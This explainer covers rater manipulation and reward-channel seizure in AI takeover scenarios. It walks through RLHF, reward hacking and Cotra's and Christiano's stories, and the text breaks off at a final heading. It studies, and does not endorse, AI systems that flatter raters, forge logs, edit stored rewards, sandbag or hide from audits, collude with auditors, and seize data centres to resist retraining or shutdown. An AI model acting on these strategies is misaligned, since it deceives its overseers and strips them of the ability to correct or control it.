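# Rater manipulation and seizure of the reward channel in AI takeover stories

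## How human ratings reach the AI as reward

Rater manipulation and seizure of the reward channel are two ways an AI system could get high scores in training without doing what its developers want. In rater manipulation, the AI gives the people who judge its work a false picture of it. In a seizure, the AI takes control of the machinery that turns their judgements into a training signal, so that they can no longer mark it down. Both occur in AI takeover stories, which researchers write to work out how AI systems might gain power that humans cannot take back. In some of these stories the AI is still deceiving its raters at the end, while in others it eventually takes control of its ratings, by force if necessary.

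The stories build on a real training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward records how well it did, and training strengthens or weakens the behaviour accordingly. In RLHF, the reward comes directly or indirectly from human judgement.

### From an action to a weight update

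A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and further training on example conversations teaches it to answer a question instead of merely continuing it. RLHF starts with the resulting model, which can follow instructions. The basic recipe in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is to train a second model on human preferences, then use that model's scores to improve the first.

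Suppose an online shop's payment page fails for some customers, and an AI has to find the fault, fix it and report back. It reads the code, changes a few lines and writes that the page now works. The AI's developer runs the task several times, and the attempts differ because the AI picks its words partly at random. A rater, whose job is to judge such work, reads two of the reports, glances at their logs and picks the better one.

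Human judgement is too slow and expensive to cover every attempt in a long training run. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a network that takes in a task and an attempt and puts out a single score, r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two attempts A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores two attempts 2 and 1, it assigns a probability of about 73% to a rater preferring the first. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Only the gap between scores matters, so the scores reflect which attempt looked better to raters and aren't tied to an outside standard of good work.

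The AI then tries new tasks, the reward model scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the AI's weights so that the words and actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much training can change the AI to raise its score. If a confident report on the payment page scores 2 where other attempts average 1, the update makes confident reports more likely, whether or not the page works.

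An episode is all the actions that share one reward. Lambert explains that in standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one answer. For an agent repairing a payment page, an episode would include every command and edit up to the final report.

RLHF is now only part of the training that follows pretraining. Automatic checks often supply the reward for mathematics and code, and a language model may replace the human rater. The stories mostly apply to these methods too, since people still write the checks, choose the rating model and decide when either has gone wrong.

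### The reward channel

The reward channel is the chain of steps between the payment page and the weights. An AI could interfere at any step.

| Link | In the payment-page task | What corrupting it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the world | Customers' payments succeed or fail | The AI makes thousands of tiny purchases itself, so that the failure rate drops |
| Sensors and reports | Error logs, test results, the AI's own report | The AI deletes log entries or reports a test it never ran |
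| The rater's belief | The rater concludes that the page works | The AI describes a doubtful repair so smoothly that the rater does not check it |
| The rating entered | The rater gives the attempt 9 out of 10 | The AI threatens the rater, or logs in under the rater's name |
| The number stored | A database holds the 9 | The AI overwrites a 2 with a 9 |
| The weight update | The training program reads the number and changes the weights | The AI alters the program so that it skips low numbers |

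A reward model adds another target, because an AI can fool the reward model without fooling any person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research plan for this kind of training, reproduces a demonstration from Atari games. The experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward rose while its true game score collapsed. When people keep giving feedback during training, they can notice such exploits and correct the reward model.

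The same plan separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming, but preventing tampering requires something closer to computer security, because the agent may target the feedback, the observations, the code or the memory that stores the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formally analyzes the kinds of tampering.

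### Reward hacking and situational awareness

An AI can benefit from a weak link without understanding any of this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards differ from what the designer actually prefers, and defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting that difference. In the paper's example, a system was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw, but it learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp on screen, so the raters rewarded it. The system didn't need any notion of a rater to learn this, because trial and error produced the pose and the ratings reinforced it.

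Situational awareness would make the same failure deliberate. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra uses the term for a cluster of skills that includes understanding the outside forces that shape you and how your actions affect those who have power over you. For an AI, this means knowing that it is a trained model, who trains and rates it, and how. Cotra treats situational awareness as a spectrum: a video game character has none, a dog may learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a university student may know exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks. Cotra expects a very capable AI to understand its position at least as well as the student does, because its training data and its work would be full of evidence about that position.

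Ngo and colleagues argue that an AI with this knowledge could behave as intended most of the time and exploit errors only where it predicts that nobody will notice. It might agree with whatever views the rater has expressed, or work out whether it is in a simulation and therefore which misbehaviour would be penalised. Penalties then become an unreliable way to correct misbehaviour. Suppose a rater marks the AI down for falsely claiming to have run a test, and its later reports contain no such claim. The AI may have become honest, or it may have moved on to claims that raters cannot check, and nobody could tell which from the ratings alone.

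Even with better ratings, an AI might come to pursue something about the physical mechanism of reward, such as the number its supervisor records. A perfectly specified reward function would not rule this out, because tampering with the mechanism can bring high reward under any function.

When Ngo and colleagues wrote, the evidence for situational awareness was scattered. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. Researchers have since watched situational awareness grow during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, tracks the written reasoning of the company's o3 model through a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of samples in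 which the model remarked that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about graders and oversight in general also rose on tests of both alignment and ability, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

A model may represent more internally than it writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined distinguishes evaluation from deployment somewhere in its internal layers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that a monitor of internal activity in its Claude Opus 4.8 model detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such awareness does not by itself amount to deception. In the OpenAI work, reasoning about graders accompanied good behaviour as well as bad, and the model was sometimes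 wrong about what the grader rewarded. But every story of deliberate rater manipulation requires an AI that is aware of being graded, and current models have some of that awareness.

### Manipulation or seizure: the borderline cases

Whether humans can still find the error and lower the reward is a better test for telling rater manipulation from seizure of the reward channel than which link the AI corrupts alone. If they can, and the AI got its rating by giving raters false or slanted beliefs, the case is rater manipulation. If the AI controls enough of the channel that they cannot, it has seized the channel. "Humans" here means everyone in a position to oversee the AI, with the tools they actually have, not just the individual rater.

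Flattery is the mildest case, and it has already happened. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the change to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, the model had done well on the company's standard tests and trial users had liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, saw the problem clearly by Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned this, and people were still able to notice the problem and undo it.

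A forged report also counts as manipulation, as long as a record of the truth exists outside the AI's control. For example, the shop's bank statement would show that a claim about the payment page was false.

An AI that hacks a camera has taken over part of the reward channel, but that alone is not a seizure. For example, a warehouse robot might feed its raters old footage of tidy shelves. Much like the raters who watched the claw, they would believe a misleading picture. If one of them can walk into the warehouse, see the shelves and enter a low rating, humans still control the reward. The hack becomes a seizure when the AI can also keep out that rater and anyone who comes to install a second camera.

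A rater whom the AI has threatened knows that the work is bad but gives it a 9 out of fear. This isn't manipulation, because she has no false belief. It is a seizure only if the threat also deters everyone who could overrule her. If a colleague can replace the 9 with a 2, the AI has coerced one person but failed to secure the channel.

The edited database similarly falls between the two definitions. The rater judged correctly and entered an honest 2, and the AI changed it to a 9. Humans can reverse this tampering if an engineer finds the original in a backup. If the model has already been trained on the false number, the engineer can return to an older copy of the model, or correct the reward and train again. Cotra's list of what an AI might do for reward once it is at large in the world pairs editing the reward with preventing anyone from overwriting it later. Preventing this makes the edit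 a seizure, and is much harder than the edit itself because the AI has to guard the backups and the older copies of itself as well as the number.

The hardest case to classify is a rater who sees only invented records. Nobody threatens him, and he is free to give a low rating, but he never does because every log, photograph and message that reaches him shows excellent work. If other people can still get at the facts, this is manipulation, though very thorough. But if the AI controls every source that anyone could consult, and can corrupt any new one, then humans cannot find the error, and their power to lower the reward is useless. By the test, the AI has then seized the reward channel, through deception rather than force.

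The boundary is therefore a matter of degree and depends largely on time. People could in principle find both an error that takes an afternoon to uncover and one that takes ten years, but in a fast-moving crisis only finding the first would help much. Being able to correct the reward also doesn't mean the harm can be undone. The company can lower the AI's rating after the shop's money is gone, but that doesn't recover the money.

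Whether an AI manipulates its raters or seizes the reward channel affects how a story can end. Manipulation works only as long as humans don't find the error in their ratings, and every new log, suspicious colleague or independent test could reveal it. Humans who find it may respond badly, by training the AI to hide better, but they can try again, which they can't do after a secure seizure. In Cotra's story, an AI named Alex manipulates its raters in the laboratory and takes control of its rewards after its release.

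## Cotra's story: deceive first, seize control later

In July 2022 Cotra published the story of Magma, an imaginary AI company that trains a single model, Alex, to do the work of a scientist. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold.

Cotra's first assumption, which she calls "racing forward", is that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that "human feedback on diverse tasks" scales far enough that doing more of it, with bigger models and harder tasks, eventually produces an AI that can advance science on its own. This is her name for RLHF, mixed with automatic measures such as game scores, on everything from mathematics to business advice. The third assumption is a naive safety effort, in which companies work hard on everyday safety but take only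 basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible and doesn't defend it. She adopts the first and third for argument's sake, because she wants to know what would happen without special precautions before asking which precautions would help. But she worries that both could come true together, since the least cautious developers would set the pace in a race.

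The story makes other simplifications. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one long run, keeps it in a laboratory until it is ready, and releases it into a world that AI has barely changed. Cotra expected real development to be more gradual, with many specialised models that companies keep training after release, but she thought the argument would mostly carry over.

### In the laboratory

Alex uses a computer as a person would, looking at a screen and pressing keys. Magma trains it to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and finally uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Raters reward good conduct as well as good work. For instance, some games give Alex a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and winning that way may earn much less reward than losing honestly. When researchers find a bad habit, they write tasks that tempt Alex into it, penalise Alex for giving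 in, and then test it on tasks they held back. By the end, Alex passes every safety test they can devise.

Cotra doubts that this would make Alex honest, because honesty doesn't get the most reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have got more reward by hiding the discovery. Magma's raters surely hold some false beliefs too, and where Alex knows better, it gets more reward by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Alex can also get more reward by seeming kinder or more hard-working than it is, much as a barista acts friendlier to get tips. And it can improve what raters notice while making what they don't notice worse. For example, it might make Magma's supply chain cheaper from day to day but more exposed to a rare and very costly shortage.

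Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, on whose blog the report appeared, wrote a shorter version of the argument. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* he compares two rules that an AI might learn from ratings: answer honestly, accurately and helpfully, or work out what the judge will think is correct and say that. The rules do equally well when the judge is right, but the second does better when the judge is wrong. If the judge is wrong about two questions in a hundred, the honest rule earns 98 good ratings and the other earns 100. Karnofsky considers the objection that an AI would be unlikely to learn a complicated rule for such a small gain. He replies that telling the truth is also complicated when questions are open-ended, and that the extra reward would justify the added complexity for a capable enough system.

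An AI that follows the second rule is playing the training game, and it may tell the truth nearly all the time. Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the report, also by Cotra, describe cruder methods Alex might use, such as editing its logs before raters see them, altering the rating page so that a thumbs-down counts as a thumbs-up, or bribing an employee. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would try any of these in the laboratory, since softer manipulation is often easier and people would punish a hack severely if they found it. But if Alex tried one and it worked, the next weight update would strengthen whatever had led to the attempt.

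Cotra concedes that manipulation in the laboratory doesn't necessarily threaten humanity. Students, advertisers and politicians often distort the truth to win approval, and the world survives the harm they do. Her argument is that training has taught Alex some strategy other than simple honesty and obedience. That strategy looks like honesty under close supervision, but it might lead to something much worse once supervision weakens.

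### Fixes that change the game without ending it

Magma could hire better raters. The Cold Takes appendices describe a chain in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. Alex might conclude that somebody better informed is always watching, but the chain has to end, and Alex would know roughly where. It could always behave as if the best raters Magma can afford were judging it, and deceive those raters where it can. Karnofsky sees the same problem with audits. If a panel examines every hundredth answer more closely, training favours answers that convince the panel.

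Raters could also ask Alex to justify what it does. This works well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check. But in economics or policy, the argument that persuades most people may be wrong, and training would reward Alex for finding it.

More varied training looks promising because it has fixed simpler mistakes. An AI that learns to collect gems in a maze where every gem is yellow may go after yellow things instead, and using gems of many colours would probably prevent this. Likewise, if raters had many different biases, honesty might be the only policy that pleased them all. Cold Takes grants that Alex might often be less manipulative if it couldn't tell whether a conservative or a liberal was judging it. But it could still look for clues about the rater, and flattery works on nearly everyone. Variety might even make things worse, because a few simple habits are enough for a narrow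 set of tasks, while constant surprises favour an AI that works out each time how to get the highest reward.

In adversarial training, engineers might stage a security hole that seems to let Alex fill in its own scores, then penalise it for using the hole. Alex would grow wary of such opportunities, including some real ones. But it wouldn't have to be wary of a flaw it could recognise only because it understood, say, computer hardware better than any human does, since Magma's engineers could hardly have planted it. The more science Alex does, the more such flaws it is likely to find.

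Honesty would be rated as highly as the training game only if training contained no case in which Alex could see that deception would improve its ratings. Even then, the ratings would favour neither strategy, and something else about training would decide which one Alex learned. The argument is convincing that mistaken ratings push Alex towards deception, but it gives less indication of how strongly. If Magma's fixes left only a few small opportunities for deception, other tendencies of the training process might outweigh them and leave Alex honest.

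Cotra thinks it unwise to rely on this. The Cold Takes appendices describe evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will learn to approach purple ones instead. If they could make many correct predictions like this in different areas, they would have shown that they understand how training fails to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. In 2022 she expected little evidence from other experiments, because models lacked the situational awareness to play the training game. Models have since gained some of that awareness, and in 2026 Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which real AI agents had worked out a way to cheat.

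### After release

Once Alex has passed its tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and puts them to work on computer chips, robots and AI itself. The copies read and write far faster than people. Their work also speeds up further work, because better chips let Magma run more copies, profits pay for more chips, and AI research makes every copy more capable. Cotra imagines decades of innovation happening in months, with Magma's researchers struggling to follow it.

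Humans at Magma still rate the copies, and Magma still trains the copies on those ratings. But a rater can no longer judge how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so Magma relies on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. The copies have also written most of the software and designed most of the hardware that anyone would use to look more closely.

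Engineers call a change like this distribution shift, meaning that a model now faces situations unlike those it was trained on. Cotra worries that Alex will apply what it learned very well in the new situations, whereas the usual worry is that a model will fail to apply it. If Alex learned in the laboratory to make clever plans for getting reward, it may keep making them in a world where a different plan works best.

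### The argument for seizing control

Her argument that an Alex bent on reward would eventually take over has five steps:

1. After release, Alex goes on planning to get as much reward as possible.
2. If Alex permanently controlled its own rewards, it could always give itself the maximum.
3. While humans control the rewards, Alex cannot always get the maximum.
4. As the copies grow more capable relative to humans, an attempt to seize control becomes more likely to succeed.
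5. At some point, therefore, the attempt offers more expected reward than continuing to please humans.

Cotra argues that Magma couldn't get around the third step by promising top marks for everything, because training would then stop working. If an AI earned 10 out of 10 for every attempt at repairing the payment page, whether or not customers could pay, the weight update would not favour the repairs that worked. So Magma has to give lower scores for worse results, and people would also sometimes give less than the maximum by mistake. Alex will therefore always miss out on some reward under human control.

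That argument is good as long as Magma wants to improve Alex. A company satisfied with Alex could stop updating the weights and give full marks every time, and then only human error would keep the reward below the maximum. Under the racing-forward assumption, though, companies always want to improve their models. The argument also doesn't establish how much reward Alex is missing. If Alex already gets nearly full marks, seizing control adds little reward, and whether that is worth the risk depends on the odds of success and how bad failure would be.

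The second step needs an AI that cares about its reward after the current episode, but Magma trains Alex to maximise reward only up to the episode's end. If the episode ends this afternoon and Alex cares about nothing later, it might still want to raid the data centre and guard it until its reward is safely stored, but it would gain nothing more from permanent control. Cotra's account of punishment, below, describes one way Alex might come to care about later reward.

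The first step depends on what Alex takes reward to be. Cotra considers several possibilities, from a number in a database to the raters' beliefs, and expects nearly all of them to give Alex a reason to take over once it is strong enough.

### Why punishing a failed attempt may teach patience

Alex might misjudge its strength and try to seize control too early. If Magma, making only a naive safety effort, caught Alex getting round the company's security, it would give Alex a large negative reward, search its past behaviour for anything similar to penalise, and build new tests around what it found. Cotra expects all this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that people can detect. But it would teach Alex to avoid anything that humans could discover and punish later. Alex would still have reason to attempt a well-prepared coup, because if it succeeded quickly, nobody could lower the reward afterwards.

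In his Cold Takes retelling, Karnofsky spreads the story across the whole economy. Companies catch some of their AI systems embezzling money and retrain them or switch them off. The systems that remain in service are better at avoiding detection. Accidents become rarer with each round, and most people conclude that AI is getting safer.

Late punishment may also make Alex more far-sighted, as Cotra explained in a discussion with readers of the report. Suppose Magma rewards an action today, learns next month that it did harm, and goes back to lower the reward and train again. The final number, after all the revisions, then shapes Alex. If Alex understood this, it might accept a low reward today because it expected to control the data centre later and raise the number itself. Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credits with introducing her to many of the key arguments, added that even an AI with only short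 tasks would then have a reason to care who controls the records in future.

An Alex that expects a careful audit next month has less reason to fool its rater today. In Cotra's view, this far-sightedness improves Alex's everyday behaviour but also gives it a motive for taking over.

### If Alex wants something other than reward

Cotra thinks it quite plausible that Alex will not end up wanting reward. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans came to want companionship, money and prestige. Training might similarly leave Alex with a mix of motives that once helped it earn reward. Whatever those motives are, she expects the copies of Alex to satisfy them better if humans can't retrain the copies or switch them off. Alex would then be a schemer, which earns high ratings in the laboratory only to protect its other aims. It would seize the reward channel to stop humans from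 using it to change Alex, and it might not care what number was stored there afterwards.

Cotra doesn't rule out that one of these motives could be a wish to help people, since such a wish would have earned reward early in training. But a drive to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly would have earned reward as well. Once Alex understands its situation, it would play the training game in the same way with any of these motives, so raters could no longer tell from its ratings whether it wanted to help people. And since honesty sometimes earns less reward, training would work against an Alex that acted too directly on a wish to help.

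One objection is that moral rules might restrain Alex even if its goals did not, just as most people don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra answers that copies of Alex would be more like people living under the near-absolute control of a group that didn't share their values, and that such people wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel. She can imagine Alex having enough scruples to limit the bloodshed, but finds it much harder to imagine it having scruples that would leave humans in charge.

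This part of the argument covers more kinds of AI than the part about reward, but it assumes that Alex's motives extend well beyond the task at hand. An AI that only wants to finish each job neatly has little reason to take over the world. Karnofsky expects AI to develop far-reaching aims because companies will keep pushing it towards more ambitious and open-ended work. However, he says in the Cold Takes post that he finds his argument for this step less convincing than the rest.

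### What depends on the assumptions

The first half of the story, in which Alex manipulates its raters, requires fewer assumptions than the second. Alex must understand its situation, raters must make mistakes that Alex can predict, and training must keep favouring whatever the raters reward. It doesn't require a race or an AI that could defeat humanity. Better oversight might prevent the manipulation, and Cotra names two directions that go beyond a naive safety effort: reading a model's internal computation, and using AI to help people check AI. In 2022 she saw no strong evidence that either could reliably keep up.

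The second half of the story depends on much more than the first. Alex can seize control only if human feedback scales that far. Some machine-learning researchers objected in 2022 that it never would, but AI progress since then has made this one of the weaker objections. Alex's opportunity also depends on so many copies arriving so suddenly. If development were gradual, there would be other models almost as capable as Alex, which could help people supervise it. Cotra calls this the most important possible exception to her claim that the argument carries over to more realistic settings. She doubts that such models would be easy to use well, or that there would be much time to do so.

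Selection for patience depends almost entirely on the naive safety effort, because it requires Magma to respond to an attempted coup by adjusting the rewards and carrying on. Magma could shut Alex down instead, but Cotra replies that Magma would lose a lot by doing so if a competitor were about to release something similar. This step therefore depends on the race as well.

One critic has argued that a basic precaution might be enough to prevent the takeover. Magma could train a second copy of Alex as a monitor, using examples of dangerous actions. The critic reasons that if humans would recognise preparations for a coup as bad when shown them, the monitor could learn to recognise them too, so a disaster would require a gross failure of oversight. Cotra is more guarded about schemes that set copies of a model to expose one another. She thinks many versions are possible and that all of them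 would take considerable care to get right.

None of the three assumptions settles what Alex will want. Cotra argues that it will keep pursuing reward after its release or pursue some other ambitious goal. A reader could therefore accept the race, the powerful AI and the careless company, but still reject the ending.

### Objections and replies

Several readers of the report raised objections about Alex's motives. One pointed out that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that this needn't produce an AI that values reward. Neuroscientists, for example, know that stimulating certain parts of the brain is rewarding, yet they don't do it to themselves. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about what Alex values. Her claim was that training favours working out what would earn the most reward and doing it, a strategy that AIs with many different motives could follow.

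This reply defends the laboratory half of the story better than it defends the ending. Two AIs that behave identically while humans are in control may act differently once a coup becomes possible, depending on what each wants. Cotra has to answer that nearly all the likely motives favour a takeover, so the argument about other motives matters as much as the one about reward.

Another reader doubted this, arguing that raters want many things that hardly ever conflict with reward in the laboratory, such as not harming people and not taking power from them. Because these lessons are simple and consistent, Alex should learn them early and hold them strongly, and any plan for a takeover would have to override them. Cotra replied that the pressure towards manipulation is constant. She thought that in almost every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being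 a little less than fully open.

Cotra's reply gives a reason to expect small deceptions, but less clearly a reason to expect violence, since small deceptions would often have been rewarded in the laboratory and an attack on the raters would not. Whether an AI trained this way would also use force depends on what it learned from those rewards. It may have learned a general policy of getting reward by any means, or a collection of habits that includes flattery and excludes violence. Cotra expects something closer to the general policy because Alex's tasks are so varied and it plans so well, but the ratings alone are consistent with either.

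The reader also suggested that Alex might learn a human-like preference for rewards that come soon, which would make a long and risky plan unattractive. Cotra replied by pointing to the late corrections to reward. Another reader expected Magma to train Alex on quick results. She told him or her that the corrections needn't slow training, because Magma could give a provisional reward immediately and revise it as more information came in. Both readers partly conceded. The first accepted that Alex might learn to care about the distant future, but still thought its goal could be a long-term version of making people happy.

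Another objection was that Alex could gain control of its reward by taking over just the data centre, or Magma itself, at much less risk than taking on all of humanity. Cotra's reply to someone else applies here. She argued that once a group of AIs has tried to escape human control, it is in effect at war with humanity, because humans could still destroy the buildings that house its computers. To hold even one data centre securely, the AIs would therefore have to be able to stop anyone who might attack it. She thought this would probably involve some violence, perhaps on the scale of past conquests by technologically superior peoples, but she was unsure whether it would mean killing everyone.

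## Christiano's stories: good appearances, with and without force

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, has written two stories in which AI systems learn to make the world look good to people. In the first, from 2019, humans lose control so gradually that there may be no moment when it happens. The second, from 2021, follows a similar course until machines seize sensors and datacenters and kill people who get in the way. In both stories many kinds of AI already run much of the economy, whereas Cotra's story has one company and one model.

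### Getting what people can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can run trial and error on an enormous scale. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and making people richer on paper is easier to measure than giving them real control over resources.

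Eventually, improving the measures no longer gives people what they wanted. Companies that once profited by serving consumers now profit by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. Police reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they have. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives as a human precedent CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and inform promotions. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

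For a while, people spot these problems and choose better measures. But as the world becomes more complex, choosing measures also requires trial and error, so it too comes to serve some easily measured goal. Countries that slow down fall behind, and the AI systems have learned, among other things, to create the appearance of prosperity. Because people do get richer for a time, thoughtful observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong.

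This is rater manipulation on the scale of a society, with voters, customers and shareholders as the raters. They keep the power to correct the systems but gradually lose the ability to see what needs correcting. If they lose that ability completely, deception has the same effect as a seizure.

### Whether the quiet ending stays quiet

Clarke lists five obstacles that might keep people from eventually noticing the problem and correcting it. Whoever gives up AI first loses to competitors, people who profit from AI lobby against new rules, the evidence is ambiguous, society forgets how to manage without AI, and the AI systems themselves may oppose correction. One critic argues that only the last obstacle could make the problem permanent, because people can change a system that doesn't resist, much as YouTube changed a recommendation algorithm that had maximised clicks. That seems largely right,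 because the other obstacles explain a long delay better than a permanent loss of control.

How an AI would resist depends on how far ahead it plans. In Clarke's example, a police AI that minimises complaints before the end of the day has no reason to spend years changing public opinion, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general AI might divide its opponents or cut off money for research into better systems.

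In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the post hid a military takeover and could leave readers thinking that no robot army ever seizes the world. Christiano agreed that the first part was misleading in this respect. He had described the last period when people could still have prevented disaster, and he expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year.

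Christiano put the violence late because he thought it would be fairly easy to build AI that avoids killing people. Developers could train it to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people find acceptable. Shulman pointed out that such an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognise as suspicious, so those steps would earn low reward. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but only at a late stage. Shulman still doubted that a partial loss would last long. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to repair the damage, and that people who had lost the power to repair it would lose nearly everything.

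In a December 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano said that his default picture of failure was still a gradual drift. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and cannot work out whom to hold accountable. The drift is peaceful because people don't push back hard. If they did, Christiano expected something more like an outbreak of violent conflict, in a world where AI systems run most of the militaries that matter.

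### Judging AI by its results

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published in April 2021, begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping; design robots, military drones and other AI systems; and decide which companies to invest in. The United States wants its boom to go at least as fast as China's, because a few years' delay could make a country irrelevant.

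At first people understand roughly what is going on. Soon they can't tell whether a factory design is good, because they don't know what the robots inside are doing or why. An argument for an investment may depend on strange predictions about electricity prices. People therefore start to judge results instead of plans. They can see that a company pays its shareholders, that customers like its products, that the numbers in their bank accounts go up, and that American cities survive in elaborate war games.

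Several AI systems fake good results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client can't withdraw the funds. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything there seem fine.

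These problems are easy to fix. When a client discovers a fraud, even much later, the adviser gets a large negative reward. When someone corrects an audit, the factory's reward follows the corrected figures, with a penalty added. Satellites check what is happening in the city. The AI systems learn that an early report is only a clue to people's final judgement, which includes whether anything looks suspicious next year.

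### What each fix teaches

A simple calculation shows what these fixes do to an AI that cares about the final judgement. Suppose a fraud earns 1 more point of reward than honest work if nobody ever discovers it, and 10 fewer if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected gain is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

The fraud raises the expected reward if the chance of discovery is below about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to about 1%. Waiting longer before settling the reward also helps, because a Ponzi scheme that looks sound after six months may have collapsed after two years. Both changes deter more frauds, but no penalty deters a fraud that nobody will ever discover.

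As with Alex, people can't tell from good ratings whether an AI has become honest or merely careful not to get caught. In the 2021 story, every AI learns to avoid frauds that people will eventually recognise, and data on past frauds helps it learn which ones those are.

Christiano returned to this problem in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where he described a range of ways an AI might get undeserved reward. It might flatter people, write code that breaks the tests, forge logs, or compromise a server so that investigators find nothing wrong. At the extreme, AI systems might collectively disempower humanity so that nobody could go back and change the ratings. More extensive evaluation is partly meant to catch the milder tricks, but it also gives an AI a reason to try something more drastic.

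Like Cotra, Christiano thought that punishing an AI for, say, disabling a server might teach it either to behave or to avoid punishment, and he found it very unclear which. He didn't expect AI systems to move steadily from small offences to large ones, because once they understand that people will detect and punish a half-measure, trying one is a mistake.

An audience member asked whether AI systems might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano answered that this depends on the systems' goals. If controlling its own computer for just thirty seconds would serve an AI's goals well, people will see many strange local failures, which could be excellent evidence of the danger. The worrying response would be to penalise the failures and carry on, as Magma does.

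### More sensors, less understanding

In the 2021 story, people use monitoring as well as penalties. They audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices and record their email to detect threats against them. If an AI corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it doing so. AI systems also predict what all the sensors will show, which helps people notice anything odd.

Meanwhile the world becomes harder to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human CEOs sound well informed only because AI assistants give them talking points. People could still shut everything down while experts investigated, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. Many people are frightened, but they have beautiful new homes and excellent products, and it isn't clear how anyone is being harmed.

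Even a serious threat can lead to a solution that nobody understands. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone knowing who sent them, cities need automated defences. New rules then make attacks traceable through many more cameras and complicated bookkeeping. In effect, harm done by a drone now lowers the reward of whichever AI was responsible. The system keeps people safe, but other AI systems built and maintain it. Similarly, people can tell that treaties between states work, because nobody is dying, but they can't say what the treaties do.

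For a time, AI watchdogs explain which developments could become dangerous, and people act on the warnings. But an AI trained to find frightening possibilities can always find one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell real dangers from invented ones. Some AI auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one that they can't demonstrate in a way humans would understand. People who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots and components, and can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI.

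By this stage, the only dangers left are those that never appear in a report. A plot that would cause a visible disaster has almost no chance of succeeding, because people would see it in the forecasts and stop it.

### Making the appearance permanent

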